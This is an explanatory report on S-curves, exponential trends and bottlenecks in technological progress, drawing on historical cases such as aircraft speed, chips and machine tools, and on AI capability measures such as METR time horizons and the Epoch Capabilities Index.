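# S-curves in technological progress, and whether AI progress on its hardest problems follows them

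## What an S-curve is and how AI progress is measured

An S-curve is a growth path that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. Many technologies have improved along such a path, but researchers who study the same artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree about whether progress on the problems AI has not yet solved will flatten, hold steady or speed up. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because researchers plot different quantities, and the same improvement can look like a plateau on one chart and runaway growth on another.

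### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it has a fixed doubling time. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and ends up flat. Its standard formula is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe a population that limits its own growth:

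y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time, and L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but does not pass. The curve is steepest at the inflection point, t0, and k sets how abruptly it rises. Equivalently, the speed of growth equals k · y · (1 − y/L), where k · y is ordinary exponential growth and the bracket is the fraction of the climb that remains. While y is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Once y passes half of L, the shrinking bracket outweighs the growing y, and each period brings a smaller gain than the one before.

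*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) defines an inflection point as the point where a curve's second derivative changes sign. On an S-curve, this is where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. A logistic curve still has half of its total rise ahead at that point, so passing it does not mean that progress has stalled.

The table below works through an invented example. All four paths start at 1, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

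| Period | Linear (adds 10) | Exponential (doubles) | Faster than exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 49 | 14 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 776 | 39 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | about 22,000 | 72 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 91 |

Up to period 4 the exponential and logistic columns are nearly the same, and noisy data could easily hide the difference.

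### Time, inputs and users

A claim that a technology follows an S-curve is incomplete unless it specifies both axes. The usual chart plots performance against time. Plotting performance against money, computing power or cumulative production gives a different chart, as does plotting the share of people who use the technology.

The first two are easy to confuse because they often move together. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies and modelled their costs as falling exponentially with time, at a rate that depends on the technology. They treat this as a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law, an older rule, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, with each doubling of cumulative production cutting cost by the same percentage.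 *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially.

If production grows at rate r and cost falls at rate μ, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −μ/r, a relation that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) calls Sahal's identity. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, each doubling of production goes with a cost about 29% lower. If production drives the cost down and factories start expanding more slowly, the cost curve flattens against time, even though each doubling of production still lowers cost by the same percentage. A curve plotted against time can therefore flatten because inputs are growing more slowly, even when the technology is not near a limit.

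Adoption is separate from performance. The share of people who use a technology cannot exceed 100%, so its adoption curve must eventually flatten. But a technology can keep improving after everyone owns it, or stop improving before most people have tried it, so evidence of an S-curve in adoption is not evidence of one in performance, or vice versa.

### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time on an ordinary scale, a straight rising line represents exponential growth.

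When the horizontal axis is the logarithmic one, a straight line means diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The chart shows accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rising in a straight line as computing power ("compute") increases on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute as the previous one.

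Such a relationship can still produce steady progress over time if the input grows exponentially. The essay estimates from a 2020 OpenAI chart that halving a model's prediction error took about a million times more compute. It also cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. A millionfold increase takes about ten years at fourfold growth and between five and six at twelvefold growth. Improvement therefore looks steady when plotted against time, even though each additional unit of compute yields less. In February 2026, Ord concluded in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot continue forever.

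That is a good argument that this route to progress has a limit, but it does not show when progress will reach that limit or whether another method could give better returns.

### How developers train the models

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, and two kinds of training matter most for their progress. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Because people can pose almost any intellectual problem in writing, learning to predict text improves performance across many subjects.

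Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes similar attempts more likely. Since o1 in 2024, developers have used RL to train models to reason at length before they answer.

RL requires judging a large number of attempts, so it is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can check automatically and with little computation. Sums and programs that come with tests can be checked this way, but a business strategy can't, at least not in the time a training run allows.

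### Three measures of progress

**Log-perplexity**, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would score about 2.3. Text is never fully predictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero. The main weakness of the measure is that nobody can tell from a score such as 2.1 what jobs a model can do.

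**Time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. They collected 170 tasks, from picking out a file by its name (seconds) to machine-learning projects of many hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, with automatic scoring. Finally, a logistic regression for each model related its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

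p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The regression estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same equation gives p = 0.8, and it is shorter than h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

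The S-curve in this equation describes how one model's success varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in the estimate, so any trend over time is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. As of 2025, the estimated time horizon had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling roughly every seven months. Whether that trend is exponential is disputed, and Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve to later data from the same project.

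A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, however long the model works on them. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the human times are also less reliable, because METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

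The shape of the curve also depends on whether progress is plotted against time or compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Their model assumes the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. Horizon growth slows over time in this forecast, but the relationship between horizon and compute doesn't change.

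**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines many tests into one score per model. A benchmark, or standard test set, is informative only over a limited range, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to join such tests together, which the research institute Epoch AI uses for the index. They assume that

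score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The resulting scale has no upper bound. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scale rests on the assumption that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. For instance, several Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A general index can therefore rise steadily while one skill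 lags.

### Why the vertical axis matters too

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon can therefore describe the same models over the same years. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". The same models' scores on a single benchmark form an S-curve, because the score cannot exceed 100%.

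*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same improvement can level off on one measure and grow rapidly on another. Suppose a task has many independent steps and fails if any step fails. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.5%, that length doubles to about 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is nearly 700. Success per step rises only from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a plateau, while the length of task the model can complete grows tenfold. The calculation is only a sketch, because real steps are not independent and a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake.

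A percentage score that levels off near 100% does not show that the models have stopped improving, and a time horizon that grows exponentially does not show that some underlying ability is growing explosively. The right measure depends on how the AI is used. Someone who checks an AI's work every hour gains little from fewer errors once each hour's work is almost always right, but someone who wants to hand over a whole project gains from every further reduction in errors.

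### Bottleneck problems

Averages can also hide the one part of a job that AI cannot yet do. In this report, a bottleneck problem is an unsolved problem that holds back a whole system no matter how much the other parts improve.

One example of a bottleneck is software work without clear feedback. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Failed runs also suggested that models struggled to seek out relevant information for themselves. If an AI writes all the code for a project in minutes but cannot tell whether the result is what the customer needs, the project can go no faster than the person who checks it. In data that ended in early 2025, however, scores on the messier tasks were rising at a similar pace to scores on the cleaner ones.

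The other example is the supply of compute for experiments in AI research. If better algorithms come mainly from large experiments, a laboratory whose AI systems write code instantly will still have to wait for chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this bottleneck in their model, which therefore rules out AI speeding up its own development through software alone. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable.

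## Why one approach slows down and when another takes over

A technology such as flight or computing usually advances through several approaches. An approach is one way of solving a problem, such as the propeller engine or the jet engine, and each has its own limit. When an approach slows down, progress on the whole problem continues only if someone has a better one and someone else will fund it.

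### Why gains shrink

Sometimes an approach slows down because it is nearing a physical limit. A steam turbine turns heat into work, and thermodynamics caps the share it can convert at 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600°C and water at 30°C, the cap is about 65%. Engineers can raise the cap by using hotter steam, until the metal fails, but they can't exceed the cap by spending more money.

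Most approaches slow down before they reach such a limit, because engineers make the easy and promising improvements first. Even a team that tests designs at random and keeps the best one so far will slow down, because the nth design has a 1-in-n chance of beating all the earlier ones. On average, the team sets about 3 records in its first 10 trials, 5 in its first 100 and between 7 and 8 in its first 1,000, so each tenfold increase in trials adds only two or three. A new approach gives the team new designs to test, and early trials often bring improvements again, although the first results may be worse than the old approach's best.

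A growing industry can hide this slowdown for decades by hiring more researchers, so progress looks steady even though each gain takes more effort than the last.

The last cause is a loss of investment. Customers may have no use for further improvement, or investors may move their money to a rival approach. In either case, more money could restart progress, whereas it could not if the approach had reached a physical limit.

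### What Moore's law cost

The best-known measurements of rising research effort come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

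In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors. They divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Estimates of the industry-wide fall range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending counts as relevant.

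As with chips, research productivity fell for seed yields, by about 5% a year, and at more than 85% of the firms in a broader sample. A follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, found the same pattern outside the United States.

One objection is that exponential growth is the wrong baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. On that view, it is not surprising that the later doubling takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They define an idea as a proportional improvement and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The data don't show that researchers have become worse at adding transistors, but they do give anyone who expects exponential growth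 to continue a reason to ask whether the research effort behind it can keep growing too.

### Foster's model and its tests

The standard account of how one approach replaces another comes from Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey. In *Innovation*, Foster (1986) plotted performance against effort (money or engineers' time) rather than calendar time. Early effort improves performance only a little because engineers are still learning how the approach works. Gains then come quickly, and they shrink again as the approach nears its performance limit.

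In Foster's model, a successor technology has its own S-curve, which starts below the incumbent's current performance and later rises above it. Established firms tend to dismiss the successor while it is worse, and by the time it is better they have missed years of learning about it. Foster called this the attacker's advantage.

Clayton Christensen tested the S-curve model on the history of hard disk drives in two papers published in 1992. The first dealt with components, such as the heads that read the disk. Their performance followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at much higher levels in some firms than in others. Christensen suggested that forecasting a ceiling could itself cause the slowdown, because a firm that expects a technology to mature stops investing in it. New entrants had no advantage over established firms in adopting new components.

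Christensen reported in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) that new entrants had an advantage over established firms in architecture, the way a product's components fit together. Smaller disk drives stored less than large ones, so makers of big computers did not want them, but makers of desktop computers did because they cared more about size. A successor can therefore earn money for years while it remains worse on the measure that the incumbent's customers care about. People charting that measure can easily leave the successor out.

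*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), provides the main evidence against smooth S-curves. It compared yearly performance records for 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers, with the S-shape that Foster's model predicts. Most of the performance paths looked like irregular staircases, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes didn't cross at all.

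*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 yearly observations. Its "Step And Wait" model estimates the size and timing of the next jump in performance from information such as the technology's age and its number of rivals. The model predicted performance better than the logistic curve, two other S-shaped models and the exponential. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. When more technologies competed, improvements were smaller and took longer to arrive, which fits the idea that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

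Several years without improvement after a rapid climb would be strong evidence of a ceiling if progress followed a smooth S-curve, but if progress comes in steps, they may only be a wait before the next one. These results don't rule out ceilings, though, because progress that comes in steps can also end.

### How regular costs have been

Costs have followed more regular paths than these performance records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected unit costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with series of 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting. For each year in the data, they fitted each law to the earlier years only and compared its forecasts for later years with the actual costs.

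Wright's law, based on cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, based on time, did almost as well because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case. A later test in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

The forecasts were useful but imprecise. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

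This can be consistent with the staircases because the two groups measured different things. Sood and colleagues followed the performance of individual approaches, while an industry's average cost blends many products and often several generations of equipment. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, makes the same distinction, noting that its industry-wide curve includes "generational leaps" between rockets as well as learning within each design. Launch cost per kilogram fell by about 0.34% for every 1% increase in cumulative payload sent to space, or about 21% per doubling.

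The 62 technologies are also a favourable sample. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and few of the technologies they found had suffered a large fall in production. Their results therefore give little evidence about what happens to a technology when investment dries up.

### How S-curves add up to a long exponential

If successors keep arriving, a chain of S-curves can look like one exponential. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, explains Moore's law as the sum of many innovations that each followed an S-curve. Multiplying S-curves together can have a similar result, and a theorem gives the exact conditions.

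In the invented example below, three approaches follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000. They reach their inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30, all with k = 0.5. The fifth column shows the best performance available in each year, and the last shows a trend that grows tenfold per decade.

| Year | First approach | Second | Third | Best available | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
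| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 158 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 924 | 1,581 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 993 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The best available performance grows a hundredfold in the two decades up to year 30 and is exactly on the trend every ten years. It falls below the trend in years 15 and 25, but by then the next approach has almost overtaken the current one. If no fourth approach arrives, performance is a fifth of the trend in year 40 and a fiftieth in year 50.

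An observer in year 35 cannot tell from the record alone whether performance will recover. Performance is 42% below the trend, as it was in years 15 and 25, and it recovered both times. Looking for a successor would help more. A fourth approach that continued the pattern would have reached 759 by year 35, compared with the incumbent's 924, and would be rising fast. If nobody has such an approach, the earlier recoveries are weak grounds for expecting another.

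The example also depends on each ceiling being ten times higher than the one before. With ceilings of 10, 20 and 30 and the same spacing in time, the best available performance would grow roughly linearly. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new approaches that each raise the ceiling by a similar factor and arrive at fairly regular intervals.

### Kurzweil's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based a general forecast on this succession of approaches. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay, he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which people invent a new technology whenever an existing one nears a barrier, and such shifts become more frequent. His main evidence was that the price of computation had kept falling since about 1900 through five approaches: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.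 Moore's law described only the latest of these. Kurzweil concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, with a "technological singularity" around 2045.

The computing record supports part of this. Nagy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But it is hard to generalize from computing to a law, because computing kept producing successors, and a list of approaches that replaced one another leaves out the fields where no replacement came.

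Finding a successor also takes research effort. Bloom and colleagues considered an extreme case in which no existing product can improve and all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. Research productivity for the whole US economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. It would have held steady if new product lines had sustained growth without extra research effort. Productivity growth is a crude measure of invention, since it also reflects how well an economy allocates workers and capital. Still, the result suggests that the next approach doesn't turn up by itself when the old one slows down.

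### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed is a clear example of new technologies replacing old ones until the replacements stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it.

A propeller's blade tips move faster than the aircraft, and as they approach the speed of sound, drag rises sharply and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power. In April 1939 a German piston-engined aircraft set a record of 755 km/h, which no other piston-engined aircraft beat for thirty years. The first jet flew four months later and reached only about 600 km/h, so, as in Foster's model, the new technology started out slower than the one it would replace. By November 1945 a British jet held the record at 975 km/h.

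Jets also have a limit, because the air entering a fast aircraft's engine heats up as it slows down. Its temperature rises to about T · (1 + 0.2 · M²), where T is the outside air temperature in kelvin and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56°C, the air entering an engine at 3.3 times the speed of sound reaches about 420°C before any fuel is burned. A ramjet tolerates hotter air because it has no compressor or turbine to overheat. It relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the air, so it produces no thrust at rest and something else must bring it up to speed.

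The American SR-71 had turbojet engines that worked partly as ramjets at high speed, when they sent some of the air around the core. In July 1976 it set a speed record of about 3,530 km/h, which still stands.

Astral Codex Ten puts the ramjet's limit at about 3,500 km/h and adds that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second explanation for why the speed record flattened is stronger, because faster flight was possible. Unmanned ramjets had passed four times the speed of sound in the 1950s, and in 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at about 7,270 km/h, although it did not qualify for the record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. But no buyer wanted the next approach enough to pay for it. Satellites could take many of the SR-71's photographs without risking a pilot, and airlines had little use for extreme speed, especially after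 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

### Computer chips

Chip clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising. For decades before that, smaller transistors had made chips both denser and faster. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and ran at 0.74 megahertz (million cycles per second). By late 2004, its Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors and ran at 3,800 megahertz.

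Heat ended the rise in clock speed. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Shrinking transistors used to solve this problem, as Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974. If engineers make every dimension 30% smaller, they can also cut C and V by 30% and raise f by about 40%. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip runs faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

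By about 2005 the voltage could no longer fall at that rate, because transistors designed for lower voltages leak more current when they are switched off. If the voltage stays constant and the other changes go ahead, each transistor uses the same power in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Intel cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz Pentium 4. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6,000 megahertz, and only briefly.

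Transistor counts kept growing. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processing cores on one chip, and later thousands of simpler ones, which work at the same time. This suits tasks that divide into many independent calculations, such as drawing images or training neural networks, but helps much less with a program whose steps must run one after another.

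A forecaster who extrapolated clock speeds in 2004 would have been badly wrong. Clock speeds stalled, but computing kept improving as chips gained more cores. However, programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from more cores, whereas faster clocks had sped up old programs without any changes.

Progress in chips also needed buyers who would keep paying. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises about 32-fold in twenty years. Chipmakers could afford this because demand for computing also grew, whereas the market for faster aircraft had almost disappeared.

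## Why a technology solves some problems and stalls on others

Many technologies, such as multi-core chips, speed up some kinds of work far more than others. How much that matters depends on how heavily the rest of the system relies on the slower work, and on whether anyone can speed that work up.

### How progress becomes uneven

A technology suits problems with a certain structure. For example, vaccination has worked far better against measles, whose surface proteins barely change, than against HIV, which mutates quickly.

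Engineers also tend to stay with problems that suit their approach. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) argued that neither market demand nor scientific discovery alone sets the direction of technical change. In his account, each technology has a paradigm, which combines a basic design with a set of problems that engineers consider worth solving. For the microprocessor, one such problem was how to increase computing capacity. Engineers make steady progress on these problems and tend to overlook others.

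Money has a similar effect. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, observed that most firms need a return fairly soon and have to start from the plant they already own. He added that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, because nobody has formulated or pursued the rest.

A technology tends to solve the easier problems first, so the problems that remain are harder on average. Suppose a field starts with 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and each year its approach solves half of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining hard ones. In the first year it solves more than a quarter of all the problems. After five years about 40 are left, nearly all of them hard, and in the sixth year the field solves only 7% of those. Progress slows sharply even though the approach still solves the same share of each kind of problem every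 year.

But some problems are unsolved only because they have been neglected, and these may be solved quickly once somebody works on them. A list of unsolved problems doesn't distinguish them from the hard ones.

### How a bottleneck attracts effort

Rosenberg, an economic historian, wanted to know why inventors work on one problem and not another. An imbalance between the parts of a system shows engineers where to start, because one part visibly prevents the others from working at full capacity. Firms' constant desire for lower costs is too general to do this. In the 18th-century cotton industry, faster weaving created a shortage of yarn, which led to better spinning machines. These produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed.

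His most detailed case is high-speed steel. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a lathe making heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, when the previous maximum had been 18 to 22. Cutting heats the tool, and ordinary tool steel stayed hard only up to about 350°F (180°C), so machinists had to work slowly. The alloy in Taylor's tool, which contained tungsten, vanadium and chromium, did not soften appreciably up to 1,100°F (590°C).

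Factories could not reach the higher cutting speeds that the new steel allowed by fitting the new tools to old lathes. The frame could not withstand the strain, and the drive could not run fast enough. Over the next decade, manufacturers redesigned most of the machine. They made the beds and slides heavier, strengthened the feed mechanism and widened the drive belts. They also replaced the cone pulley, a primitive device for changing speed, with gears that the operator shifted with a lever. Some of these changes went well beyond what the new steel required, and the redesigned machines were used for work that the old ones had never done.

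The bottleneck could also be the cutting tool. On milling machines, which cut with a rotating tool, the cutters wore out long before the machine reached full power. One manufacturer responded with a new cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and he gave a counterexample. In the 16th century, armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making armour heavier. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the mid-17th century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. The armourers had skill and a strong incentive to succeed, but with the materials available, a suit that stopped bullets was too heavy to wear.

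He also suggested why imbalances had led to fewer inventions in farming. Factory engineers could often fix the problems they noticed, whereas farmers had to wait for specialists in fields such as genetics and soil chemistry.

Thomas Hughes's history of electricity systems, *Networks of Power* (1983), describes a similar process. Hughes called a lagging component a reverse salient, a military term for part of an advancing front that has fallen behind. In Thomas Edison's direct-current networks, the reverse salient was distance. The power lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage, which takes a tenth of the current, cuts the loss to a hundredth. Edison's networks ran at about 110 volts, and engineers had no cheap way to convert direct current between high and low voltages, so a power station could economically serve only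 customers within about a mile.

Edison reduced the problem with a three-wire layout that saved more than half of the copper, but his networks remained local. His firm had built 58 of them by 1886, according to T&D World's *Why Thomas Edison Was Both Right and Wrong About Direct Current*. Rival engineers used alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can easily raise or lower, and in 1896 a hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls began supplying it to Buffalo. Hughes saw this as a reverse salient that engineers could not correct within the existing system and that led others to build a competing one.

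Edison had difficulty sending direct current over long distances because of the limits of the converters of his day. Engineers later developed equipment that could convert it at high voltage, and direct current returned for long-distance lines, as Scientific American's *A Comeback for Electricity Tech Once Championed by Thomas Edison* reports.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a slow part limits a whole job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

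speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a new machine does 90 hours' worth of it ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the whole job takes 19 hours, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if the machine did its part instantly, the job would still take 10 hours, so it can never become more than ten times faster.

The same example shows why a bottleneck attracts effort. Before the new machine arrived, halving the slow part would have saved 5 hours out of 100. Afterwards, halving it saves 5 hours out of 19, or about a quarter of the time, while doubling the new machine's speed would save only 4.5 hours. The slow part has become the best place to look for savings, although the formula doesn't show whether savings are possible there.

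Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems, such as more detailed simulations, in which the slow part is often a smaller share of the work.

### Whether one task can limit a whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied similar reasoning to the economy. They built on economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors take up more of it. Growth may then depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

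*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert matrices, a common step in statistics, very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If these decisions take up most of a researcher's day, a faster computer speeds up the research only slightly.

How far such a task limits the total depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A common formula for total output is

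Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Take two tasks that each produce 10 units. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives a total of 5. Raising the first task's output to 1,000 lifts the total only to 9.9, and even an infinite amount would lift it only to 10. If σ is 2, the total starts at 40 and reaches about 1,210 when the first task produces 1,000, and it has no upper limit. One unsolved task can therefore cap the total if σ is below 1, but not if σ is 1 or more.

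Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used this to calculate the most an economy could gain by automating some of its tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to four shares. Jones and Tonetti use 2% for software and one third for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

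| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.5 the result equals the limit in Amdahl's law, but the assumptions differ. Amdahl's worker spends the time saved on the remaining steps, whereas this calculation leaves the output of the other tasks unchanged, which makes the gains look small. If the people AI replaced in cognitive work could raise the output of every other task by half, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80% instead of 19%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the actual gain is probably between those two figures.

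Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 as their main value of σ. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find values below 1, and recent estimates range from 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of switching tasks from workers to machines, so σ should be lower still. Spending on computers also gives some support for a low value. As computing became cheaper, computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

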